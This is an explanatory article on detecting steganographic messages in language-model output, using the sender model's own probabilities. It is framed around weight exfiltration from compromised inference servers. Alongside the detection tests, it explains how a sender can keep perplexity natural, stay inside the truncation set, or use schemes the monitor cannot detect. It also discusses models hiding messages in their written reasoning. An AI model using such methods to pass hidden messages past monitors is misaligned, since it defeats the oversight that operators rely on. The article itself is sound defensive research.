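# Detecting hidden messages in model-generated text with the sender model's own probabilities

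## What the monitor knows and what it is testing for

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, so that onlookers don't suspect the message exists. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message but leaves the result in plain view. Text from a large language model is a good hiding place because the model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes. Anyone who controls those picks can use them to encode a message while the text still reads normally. The question is whether a monitor with a copy of the same model, who can compute all the same probabilities, can tell if a given text hides a message.

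Companies that run models for the public have a practical reason to check for hidden messages, because an attacker could use them to steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server, the machine that runs the model. The server sends out huge volumes of text every day, so the attacker can hide the weights in its answers, a little at a time. But the company has its own copy of the weights and a log of the prompts, so it can recompute what the server should have done.

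The sender uses a model to write text and may hide a message in it for the receiver. The monitor inspects the text. Text that carries a hidden message is called stegotext. Ordinary text is sampled normally from the sender's model and carries no hidden message.

### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if one is in cipher. So they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless.

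Simmons had arms control in mind. The security researcher Ross Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles but not their location, and the host country needed some assurance that the report contained no other information.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why a sensor's owner can sometimes send hidden messages even if the host decrypts every transmission. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same report, the owner can send one for a hidden 0 and the other for a hidden 1, and the host sees the agreed report either way. Simmons then found a way to hide much more data in digital signatures. Some signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, and the signer can use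 a hidden message in its place. The signature still passes the public check, and a receiver who shares the signer's secret can recover the message. A sender can hide a message in a language model's sampling the same way, by supplying a message that looks random where the procedure calls for randomness.

The usual assumption about what the warden knows goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, so long as the key stays secret. Anderson applies the same rule to steganography, assuming that the warden knows the mechanism and that the prisoners' safety depends on the key alone. With a language model, this means the monitor has the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. It may also know the encoding scheme, which the sender uses to turn message bits into tokens, but it does not have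 the key that sender and receiver share.

The monitor here only reads the text. Anderson distinguishes passive wardens like this from active ones, who alter the messages they pass on. One wartime censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Rewriting can destroy a hidden message that nobody has detected, but it is a different defence with its own drawbacks.

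### How a model draws a token

At each step the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds around 100,000 tokens. Software then divides each logit z_i by a number T, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems then truncate the distribution by setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95. The resulting probabilities are the reference distribution, p.

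The running example is a toy model with four possible tokens, a, b, c and d, whose probabilities after temperature and truncation are 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 at every step. Real models compute a new distribution at each step, and the next token is nearly certain at some steps and hard to predict at others, but repeating one distribution keeps the arithmetic short. Halving the temperature would change the four probabilities to about 0.85, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01, so a monitor with the right weights but the wrong temperature has the wrong reference distribution.

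To pick a token, the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as one token's probability. Token a gets the interval from 0 to 0.60, b from 0.60 to 0.80, c from 0.80 to 0.95, and d from 0.95 to 1. The software then generates a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs the token whose interval contains it. If u is 0.87, it outputs c. Rinberg and colleagues call this method the inverse probability transform. Some serving software uses an equivalent method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Both methods pick each token with exactly its probability, and both get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which computes them from a starting number called the seed.

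A sender can interfere at this last step. Suppose an encoding scheme turns the first part of a message into the number 0.87, and the sender uses that number in place of u. Sampling then produces c. A receiver with the same weights and prompt can infer from c that the number was between 0.80 and 0.95, and so learns something about the message.

### Getting the probabilities back from a finished text

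The monitor can recover all of these probabilities without generating any text. Generation is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. When the text already exists, the model can process it together with the prompt in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) and compute the next-token distribution at every position at once. According to Rinberg and colleagues, such a pass typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation.

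Standard serving software already has the settings the monitor needs. vLLM, a widely used serving program, can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documentation lists scoring an input's likelihood as one use for the logits its software can return. The monitor applies the sender's temperature and truncation rule to the logits, then looks up the probability of the token that appears at each position. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. In the toy example, the text "a a c b a" has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.60, or about 1 in 154.

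### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The monitor has to use these numbers to choose between two hypotheses. Either normal sampling drew the text from p, or an encoding scheme chose the tokens and the text came from some stegotext distribution q.

Because the monitor does not know the key or the message, q is an average over both. In a crude scheme, the tokens a, b, c and d stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the sender scrambles the message bits with the key, then writes two per token. Someone who knew the key and the message could predict every token, but for the monitor all four are equally likely, so q is 0.25 for each.

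A test computes a score for each text and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the test flags ordinary text, and a miss occurs when it fails to flag stegotext. A looser threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of stegotexts flagged against the share of ordinary texts flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen stegotext scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary text. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

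A detector can have an excellent AUC and still miss many hidden messages. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, write answers to prompts, and then made versions with hidden messages. One method, rank encoding, uses a key to split the eight likeliest tokens into two groups, and each message bit determines which group supplies the next token. Another, synonym encoding, swaps words in a finished text, and hid between one and four bits per answer. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on rank encoding and 0.73 on synonym encoding. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, it flagged 51 of 104 rank-encoded texts and 1 of 104 synonym-encoded ones.

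The monitor probably can't accept many more false alarms if hidden messages are rare. Suppose one text in a thousand carries a rank-encoded message. Out of 100,000 texts, a detector with these error rates would catch about 49 of the 100 stegotexts and raise around 960 false alarms, so roughly 19 in 20 flags would be wrong.

### Measuring surprise

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding surprisals, which makes long texts easier to handle.

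| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| b | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| c | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| d | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to about 1.53 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, the expected surprisal of a token drawn from it. Rinberg and colleagues restate a known result that a perfectly secret and error-free scheme cannot carry more bits than the entropy of ordinary text, so the sender in this example can hide at most about 1.53 bits per token.

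The surprisal of individual tokens varies widely around the average. The mean of the squared surprisals is 3.46, and subtracting the square of the entropy leaves a variance of 1.11, so the standard deviation is about 1.05 bits. Over a text of n independent steps, the standard deviation of the average surprisal shrinks to 1.05/√n, which is about 0.11 bits for 100 tokens and 0.01 bits for 10,000. Any shift in average surprisal that an encoding scheme causes has to be large enough to distinguish from this noise.

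Perplexity is two raised to the power of a text's average surprisal per token, in bits. The text "a a c b a" has a total surprisal of 7.27 bits, or 1.45 bits per token on average, which gives a perplexity of 2.74. A long ordinary text in the example would have a perplexity close to 2.89, as if the model were choosing each token from 2.89 equally likely options.

Surprisal, entropy and perplexity all start from p alone. To compare p with a particular q, one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

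D(p||q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

The divergence D(p||q) is the average of log₂(p/q) when the text comes from p, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the crude two-bit scheme, where q is 0.25 everywhere, the four terms are 0.76, −0.06, −0.11 and −0.12, which add up to 0.47 bits per token. The order of the distributions matters, since D(q||p) for the same pair is 0.53. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) credits Christian Cachin with the first information-theoretic definition of steganographic security, in 1998. Under his definition, a system is perfectly secure when the divergence between ordinary text and stegotext is zero.

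### What the weights add

Most monitors do not have p and must estimate what ordinary text looks like, for example by learning from samples. Yan and colleagues review 60 detection methods. The recent ones among these are neural networks, usually tested on film reviews, tweets and news articles. Such a classifier learns whatever features happen to separate its training examples, and Dimgba and Williams caution that its performance depends on the texts and encoding methods in its training data.

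Another way is to score the text with a different model from the one that wrote it. Dimgba and Williams scored text written by Mistral with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, and fed measures such as average log-probability and perplexity to a simple classifier. A token may have a low probability under Gemma because an encoding scheme forced it, or merely because Mistral assigns different probabilities, and Gemma's probabilities alone can't distinguish the two. Scoring with Mistral's own weights would remove the second cause. It is hard to guess how much that would have raised the 0.73 for synonyms, but any substituted word that Mistral's own truncation rule excludes would have exposed the encoding immediately.

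Theorists have often given the warden just as little. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines detection as a game. The warden first draws samples of ordinary communication. It then gets access to a second source and must decide whether that source is the ordinary channel or a stegosystem hiding messages the warden chose. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "stegosystem" in the two cases. The encoder also works only from samples, because nobody has characterised the full distribution of many real channels, such as the output of a person or of a video camera pointed at a complicated scene.

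*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) makes the related criticism that formal models of steganography depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as the ability to quantify exactly how plausible any possible text is. That assumption does seem unrealistic for human writing. But if the text comes from a known model with known settings, and "plausible" means probable under that model, the monitor can calculate its plausibility exactly, apart from small numerical errors.

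Anderson wrote that the warden's work depends on having a model of the source, and that the danger for the prisoners is that the warden's model may be better than theirs. Here the monitor and the sender have the same model. Having p therefore does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a message, because the sender can compute p too and shape the encoding to fit it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical detection cannot work on the reasoning that language models write out, because it needs a known distribution of innocent text. Building one would be circular, because it requires already knowing which reasoning hides something. Having the model's weights does not solve this. If the model itself has learned to hide messages, the text that carries them is part of p. The objection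 is much weaker when the model is innocent and something outside it, such as an attacker's software on the server, picks the tokens. In that case p is a distribution of innocent text, and the attacker must either imitate it or depart from it.

### What the monitor still lacks

Without the key, the monitor cannot run the receiver's decoder to check for a hidden message. Finding a string of random-looking bits in the text would not prove that the text contains one, because, as Anderson points out, a suitable function will extract such bits from any text in which somebody could have hidden something.

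The monitor also lacks the seed. It knows that c had a 15% chance, but not whether the generator's number at that step fell between 0.80 and 0.95. Some operators could record the seed, which would change the test considerably.

Finally, the monitor may not have the model's full input. The reference distribution depends on all of that input, so if the sender's model was also given a private instruction or document, the monitor computes its probabilities from a different prompt.

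## Perplexity tests and tests of token choice

The simplest way to use the monitor's probabilities is to check whether a text is too surprising. Suppose a sender ignores the model and uses blocks of message bits to pick tokens directly from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token then carries about 16.6 bits, but the average surprisal is at least as high, so the perplexity is at least 100,000 and the text is gibberish. The LessWrong post *using an llm perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* suggests such a filter for data centres that hold valuable weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a version where a model trained on harmless traffic scores each message and the operator flags those with unusually high perplexity. They point out that a sender who adapts to the filter can keep the perplexity natural and still encode information.

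Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, used perplexity to look for hidden messages. They trained a small neural network on film reviews and had it write texts with hidden messages (stegotexts). They then used the same network to compute the perplexity of 1,000 stegotexts at each message rate and of 1,000 human reviews. A threshold on perplexity would have separated most of the stegotexts from the reviews, but people wrote all the innocent texts, so part of the difference was between human and machine writing. Detectors at the time normally had no access to the sender's model, so Yi and colleagues also trained classifiers that did not need it. The better classifier was right roughly 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the texts and the encoding.

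The monitor's comparison is harder in this case because the ordinary text and the stegotext come from the same model. But the monitor also has much better information, because it can use that model's own probabilities.

### Subtracting the expected surprisal

Raw perplexity is hard to interpret because its normal level depends on the prompt. If a prompt asks for the text of a well-known software licence, the model is nearly certain of each token, and ordinary answers might average 0.1 bits per token. If it asks for a short story, they might average 3 bits. A sender who adds 0.3 bits per token to the licence quadruples its surprisal, but the result is still far less surprising than an ordinary story. Longer texts don't help, because the difference between licences and stories isn't sampling noise that would average out.

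The monitor can correct for this because it knows how surprising ordinary text should be at every position. It starts by adding up the surprisals s_i of the tokens in the text. Then, for each position i, it subtracts the entropy of the distribution from which the model would have drawn that token:

H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log₂ p_i(v)

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v given the prompt and the text so far. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including all the tokens that could have appeared at that position but didn't. Finally, the monitor divides by the standard deviation, which it gets from the variance of the surprisal at each position:

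V_i = Σ_v p_i(v) (log₂ p_i(v))² − H_i²

Z = Σ_i (s_i − H_i) / √(Σ_i V_i)

All of these numbers come from a single forward pass. For the text "a a c b a" in the toy model, the surprisals add up to 7.27 bits and the entropies to 7.67. The difference is −0.40 and the standard deviation is 2.36, so Z is −0.17, which is unremarkable.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that this kind of centring works for any language model. As an ordinary text gets longer, its average surprisal approaches the average of the entropies along that text, even though those entropies depend on which tokens the model drew.

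*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) shows how much subtracting the entropy can matter in a related problem, telling whether a particular model wrote a text. The researchers took 500 human-written texts from each of three collections, gave a model the first 30 tokens of each, and had it write a 300-token version. They then scored the human and machine versions with the model's own probabilities, choosing thresholds that wrongly attributed at most 1% of human texts to the model. On Wikipedia passages, average log-probability alone identified between 1% and 5% of the machine texts, depending on the model, while subtracting the entropy raised this to between 72% and 96%. Factual passages are predictable whoever writes them, so their raw probability is weak evidence of their origin. On Reddit stories, where human and machine texts are less alike,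 log-probability alone did at least as well as the version with entropy subtracted for two of the three models.

### Too predictable is also suspicious

A hidden message can make a text less surprising as well as more. If a sender in the toy model never uses c or d and keeps a and b in their original proportions, a appears 75% of the time and b 25%. The average surprisal falls from 1.53 to 1.13 bits, so a filter that flags only high perplexity would miss this text.

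In the extreme case, the text consists of a hundred a's in a row. This is the most probable text of its length, so its average surprisal, 0.74 bits, is the lowest possible. But ordinary sampling would produce it less than once in 10²² attempts, and its Z is about −7.6. Mudireddy and colleagues describe this in terms of a "typical set", the texts whose average surprisal is within a small margin of the average entropy. Almost all long ordinary texts belong to this set, and the single most probable text usually doesn't. The test should therefore be two-sided. If Z is approximately normal, flagging texts with Z above 2.58 or below −2.58 gives 1% false alarms.

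### Why the test works when tokens depend on each other

The usual statistics for averages assume independent observations, but a single token can change the distribution of every later one. Centring avoids most of this problem.

In ordinary text, the difference s_i − H_i has an expected value of zero at every step, whatever came before, because H_i is the expected surprisal given the prompt and the text so far. A running total with this property is called a martingale. The differences are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, so the standard deviation of the average shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as it would for independent draws. By the central limit theorem for martingales, Z approaches a normal distribution, provided that no handful of positions dominates the total variance and that the total variance doesn't differ too much between texts.

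Mudireddy and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to give a cruder bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution. At most 1 text in α² should have a Z beyond ±α, which would put the threshold for 1% false alarms at 10 instead of 2.58. Their argument treats the positions as independent once the text is fixed, which isn't quite right, because the standard deviation in the denominator also depends on the tokens drawn. A model that stopped writing whenever Z reached 3 could, given enough time, produce far more texts with a Z that high than the bound allows. Real models probably don't do this, but the monitor can avoid relying on that assumption by generating ordinary text with its own copy of the model and setting the threshold from the scores it observes.

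### A worked example with Huffman coding

Huffman coding is a compression method that gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. The toy model's four tokens get the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. A sender can run the method in reverse by reading the message bits and writing the token whose code they match, so the bits 0 110 10 become "a c b". If the sender has scrambled the message with the key, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the tokens appear with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 instead of the model's 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

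This scheme carries 1.75 bits per token. That is more than the 1.53 bits that any perfectly secret scheme could carry, so the text has to differ from ordinary text somehow. Its average surprisal under the monitor's p is

0.5 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 2.32 + 0.125 × 2.74 + 0.125 × 4.32 = 1.83 bits,

an increase of 0.298 bits per token. The perplexity rises from 2.89 to 3.56. The standard deviation of a single token's surprisal also rises, from 1.05 to 1.24 bits.

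To get 1% false alarms and 1% misses from a test that only looks for high surprisal, the threshold must be 2.33 standard errors above the ordinary mean and 2.33 below the stegotext mean. This requires

n = [(2.33 × 1.05 + 2.33 × 1.24) / 0.298]² ≈ 320 tokens.

The two-sided test divides its false alarms between high and low scores, so the first 2.33 becomes 2.58 and the required length rises to about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

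Real text contains many positions where the model is almost certain of the next token, and Huffman coding distorts the probabilities much more there. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the code gives each a probability of 1/2. Average surprisal at that position rises from 0.08 to 3.33 bits, and a few such steps would expose the sender. A careful sender would write the likely token at these positions and hide nothing there.

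### What the theorems guarantee

Radvand and colleagues prove bounds on the errors of the centred test that hold for texts of any length, without a normal approximation. If the model itself wrote a text of n tokens, the probability that the average surprisal differs from the average entropy by t or more is at most

2 exp[ −(n t / (2c ln K)) × min(1, t / (c ln K)) ].

K is the size of the vocabulary, c is 4√2/ln 2 (about 8.16), and t is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For small t, the exponent is proportional to n t², so the bound falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

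The main obstacle to proving this is that surprisal has no upper limit, since a token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. But in ordinary text, a token with a surprisal of at least x bits appears with a probability of at most 2^(−x). The vocabulary has K tokens, so the total probability of all such tokens is at most K × 2^(−x). Very large surprisals are therefore too rare to affect the average much, and the bound depends on the vocabulary size only through its logarithm.

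If another source q wrote the text, this argument fails, because q may often choose tokens that are very unlikely under p. Radvand and colleagues then assume a smallest non-zero probability ε, and −ln ε replaces ln K in the bound. The average surprisal settles around the cross-entropy, which is the average of −Σ_v q(v) log₂ p(v) over the positions in the text. For the Huffman scheme, this is the 1.83 bits calculated above.

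The bound is very conservative as a practical guide. Suppose the thresholds for the Huffman scheme are 0.149 bits above and below the ordinary mean, which is half the distance between the two means. By the normal approximation, about 330 tokens are enough to keep false alarms at 1%. The theorem guarantees that rate only after 127,000 tokens, or 8.8 million if the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens instead of four, because it has to hold for every model with that vocabulary, including much worse-behaved ones. The bound is useful for showing how the errors depend on the length of the text and the size of the shift.

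Because the exponent contains t², a sender who halves the shift forces the monitor to read four times as much text to get the same bound. If the sender reduces the shift in proportion to 1/√n as the text grows, n t² stays constant and the bound does not improve.

There is also a limit on how well any test could do. Radvand and colleagues consider the simple case in which each token is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. There, the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least

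½ × 2^(−n D(p||q)).

For the Huffman scheme, D(p||q) is 0.067 bits, so no test can bring both error rates down to 1% with fewer than about 70 tokens. The centred perplexity test needs five times that many, partly because it doesn't use knowledge of the scheme. A monitor who knows q can use a more powerful test.

### When perplexity stays the same

For the guarantee against misses, Radvand and colleagues assume that the cross-entropy of the unknown source differs from the model's entropy by at least some fixed amount. That is reasonable for a human author who has never heard of the test, but a sender trying to avoid detection will try to violate this assumption.

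The average shift in surprisal is the sum of two parts:

shift = [H(q) − H(p)] + D(q||p),

where H(q) and H(p) are the entropies of the stegotext and reference distributions. The divergence is never negative, but the first part can be. In the Huffman scheme the first part is 0.217 bits, because the sender's choices are more evenly spread than the model's, and the divergence contributes only 0.081. Most of what the test detects is therefore the extra randomness. If the sender's choices are instead less random than the model's, the first part is negative and can cancel the second.

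The cancellation is exact when tokens are equally likely. Suppose the model gives each of four tokens, a, b, c and d, a probability of 1/4. Every token has a surprisal of 2 bits, so every possible text has an average surprisal of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. A sender can hide one bit in each token by writing a for 0 and b for 1 and never using c or d. The perplexity test can't detect this, even though the divergence D(q||p) is a full bit per token, twelve times as large as for the Huffman scheme. The standard deviation of the surprisal doesn't help either, because it is zero with or without a hidden message.

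Exact ties are rare in real models, but the sender doesn't need them. In the original toy model, the same two-token scheme gives an average surprisal of (0.737 + 2.322)/2 = 1.529 bits. Ordinary text averages 1.533. The sender uses b much too often, which raises the surprisal, and never uses c or d, which lowers it by almost the same amount. To detect the remaining difference with 1% errors of each kind, the centred perplexity test would need about 1.5 million tokens. Yet somebody who simply looked for c and d would become suspicious after a couple of dozen, since the chance that 21 ordinary tokens include neither is below 1%. (The surprisals are also less spread out than they should be, so a test of their variance would work here.)

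More sophisticated schemes are designed to keep perplexity natural. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) compares two of them, RRC and SparSamp, with ordinary sampling. Each scheme hid a random 128-bit message in each text, using three language models and 1,000 texts per group. The median perplexities were close to those of ordinary sampling, which ranged from 74 to 81, and trained classifiers did little better than guessing, with accuracies of about 50%. The comparison uses medians because raw perplexity is noisy, and a few extreme texts badly distort the averages.

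### Turning tokens into uniform numbers

To detect the two-token scheme, the monitor has to look at which tokens the sender chose as well as how surprising they were. In the toy model, it can count them. Counting doesn't work in real text, because the distribution changes at every position and the same context rarely recurs. The monitor therefore needs a way to put choices from thousands of different distributions on a common scale.

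The probability integral transform does this by running the sampler backwards. The sampler picked the token whose interval on the line from 0 to 1 contained the random number u. The monitor knows the interval but not u, so it picks a new random point in the same interval:

w = F⁻ + r (F − F⁻)

F⁻ and F are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the token is c, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95, and r = 0.4 gives w = 0.86.

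For ordinary text, w is uniform between 0 and 1. This is because u was uniform and, given the token, was equally likely to be anywhere in the token's interval. The monitor picks w at random from that same interval, so w has the same distribution as u, though the two are almost never equal. This holds at every position, whatever the model's distribution was, so the w's across a text are independent and uniform.

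The extra random number is necessary because tokens are discrete. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes the same method for checking forecasts, notes that without it the values aren't uniform for whole-number outcomes, even when the forecasts are perfect. In the toy model, F alone could only be 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 or 1. But the random number also adds noise. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) recommends averaging over many values of r, or computing the average exactly with a formula, and finds that this makes the tests more powerful.

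In *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility*, Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi (2024) apply the transform to language models to estimate how much a model's owner should pay for a dataset. They reason that text the model could have written itself isn't worth much. So they use the model's probabilities to convert the dataset's tokens into numbers between 0 and 1, and measure how far the distribution of those numbers is from uniform. A monitor can use the same procedure to look for hidden messages.

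The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare the w's with a uniform distribution. It measures the largest gap, over all x between 0 and 1, between x and the share of values below x. In the example with four equally likely tokens, a sender who uses only a and b produces only values below 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.5. Ten tokens are enough to flag this text with a 1% false alarm rate. The table compares the two tests on the original toy model, with 1% false alarms and at most about 1% misses.

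| Sender's scheme | Shift in average surprisal (bits) | Tokens needed, centred perplexity | Tokens needed, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman coding | +0.298 | about 350 | under 800 |
| Only a and b, equally often | −0.004 | about 1.5 million | about 65 |

Neither test is always better. Huffman coding makes small changes to all four probabilities, which add up to a clear shift in surprisal without making the distributions very different. The two-token scheme makes the distributions very different but doesn't clearly shift surprisal. A monitor can run both tests if it makes each threshold a little stricter to keep the total number of false alarms acceptable.

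Rammal and colleagues stress that the values must be independent as well as uniform. In the earlier example with four equally likely tokens, suppose the sender uses two message bits to pick a token, writes it twice, and then moves on to the next two bits. All four tokens appear equally often, so the w's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they come in pairs from the same quarter of that range. Rammal and colleagues use the maximum-of-t test, which divides the values into groups of t and examines the largest in each. With groups of two, both values fall below 0.25 in one group out of 16 for ordinary text and one in four for this sender.

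### The order of the tokens matters

The monitor must order the tokens before assigning intervals to them, and the order affects what it can detect. Suppose a scheme uses only tokens with even numbers in the model's vocabulary. If the monitor lists tokens by number, permitted and forbidden tokens alternate, so the w's will still look almost uniform when many tokens have similar small probabilities. If it lists all the even-numbered tokens first, the w's cluster at the low end. Listing tokens from most to least probable is a sensible default because it reveals a preference for likely or unlikely tokens, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal this scheme.

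In theory, the complete sequence of w's keeps all the information needed for the test, because, as Rammal and colleagues point out, the text comes from the model exactly when the whole sequence is uniform and independent. In practice, no test can check for every possible kind of dependence in a sequence of thousands of numbers. They cite a result showing that the amount of data needed to decide, in general, whether data came from a given distribution grows like the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length. This is infeasible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a context of several thousand, so the monitor has to decide which departures from uniformity and independence are most likely and test for those.

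Some schemes would go undetected under any choice of order. If the sender and receiver use fresh key material at every step to select a new pair of tokens, then each of four equally likely tokens again has a probability of 1/4 from the monitor's point of view, and there is no pattern to find.

### Tokens that should be impossible

Truncation gives the monitor a much simpler test: check that every token was in the permitted set, and flag the text if any was not. If the sampling settings allow only the top 50 tokens, for example, ordinary sampling can't have produced a text in which the 51st appears. Radvand and colleagues set this case aside as trivial because a text that contains a token with zero probability under a model certainly didn't come from that model.

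The test works well against a sender who encodes with the model's full distribution instead of the truncated one. Suppose top-p truncation normally removes tokens with a combined probability of 3% at each position. Then the chance that a 100-token text contains at least one excluded token is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A perplexity test would have trouble detecting the same text, because a few moderately unlikely tokens hardly change the average. At temperature zero, only the most probable token is allowed, so choosing any other token would break the rule.

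In principle, this check never raises a false alarm, unlike every other test here. In practice, a small numerical difference between two computers can move a token across the cut-off, so the monitor needs some tolerance for tokens just outside it. Using the wrong temperature or top-p value can also make the permitted set wrong. A sender who knows about the check can easily avoid it, because the sender has the same truncation rule and can choose only tokens inside the set. This usually reduces encoding capacity only slightly, since the excluded tokens were rare anyway.

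### Pooling many short answers

A sender on a busy server doesn't need to put much in any one answer. If each answer is 30 tokens long, none of the tests above is likely to flag a subtle scheme from a single answer, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many answers to different prompts. This is easy with the centred test. The monitor adds the centred surprisals from all the answers and divides the sum by their combined standard deviation.

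Customers who pay for access to a particular open model can't see whether the provider runs it or has replaced it with something cheaper. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The auditor sends each prompt to the service once and to their own copy of the model 100 times, scores every answer, and finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the right model with the right settings, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks r, scaled to between 0 and 1, should be uniform. This is the probability integral transform again, applied to a whole answer instead of a token. The auditor has to estimate the distribution by sampling because there is no practical way to calculate it for a complete answer.

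For n prompts, they sort the ranks from lowest to highest and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Here r_(i) is the i-th lowest rank, and the term before it is approximately the value r_(i) would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the ranks are not uniform.

The choice of score also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores, including log-probability and entropy, and found that log-rank separated the models best. Log-rank is the average logarithm of the token ranks over the answer, where the model's most probable token at each position has rank 1, the next most probable has rank 2, and so on.

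Each of their audits used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, with answers of at most 30 tokens and a temperature of 0.5. The service therefore supplied at most 3,000 tokens, but the auditors had to generate 10,000 answers of their own. They simulated providers who sent different shares of their traffic, from none to all, to a substitute model. They ran 500 trials and averaged the detection rate over all the shares. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a test that couldn't detect substitution at all would score about 0.05, because they allowed 5% false alarms. The table shows the results when the substitute was a "quantized" version of the same model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory.

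| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The test often detected the 4-bit versions, whose probabilities differ noticeably, but was no better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. When the provider secretly added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Zhu and colleagues also audited real services. For Llama, their test found differences at two providers in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% when they ran the same model on a different type of graphics card.

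Scoring tokens with the model showed a practical advantage on one of the real services. A competing test, which compares answers character by character, flagged a provider of Mistral in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test's detection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test had flagged the provider in only 19% of trials even before the space was restored.

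These experiments tested for substituted models. An encoding scheme also replaces p with another distribution, but it may affect only part of the traffic. The results for 8-bit models suggest that 100 short answers are too few to detect a scheme that stays very close to p. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed scales inversely with the squared distance between the ranks' distribution and a uniform one, so a monitor with access to all of a server's traffic could do much better than one with 100 answers.

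A sender who knows the score can also aim to match its value for ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test on an adversary who fully knows the method. In the toy model, the scheme that uses only a and b never produces half of the model's tokens, yet its average log-rank is 0.347 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.373 for ordinary text.

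## Likelihood-ratio tests against a known encoding scheme

Perplexity and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests can detect many kinds of departure from the model's probabilities, but they aren't designed for any particular encoding scheme. A monitor that knows the scheme can calculate both the stegotext distribution q and the reference distribution p. The likelihood ratio is the text's probability under q divided by its probability under p. A ratio of 8 means a sender using the scheme would produce this exact text eight times as often as ordinary sampling would.

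Researchers normally follow Kerckhoffs's rule and grant the monitor this knowledge, as *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) does.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

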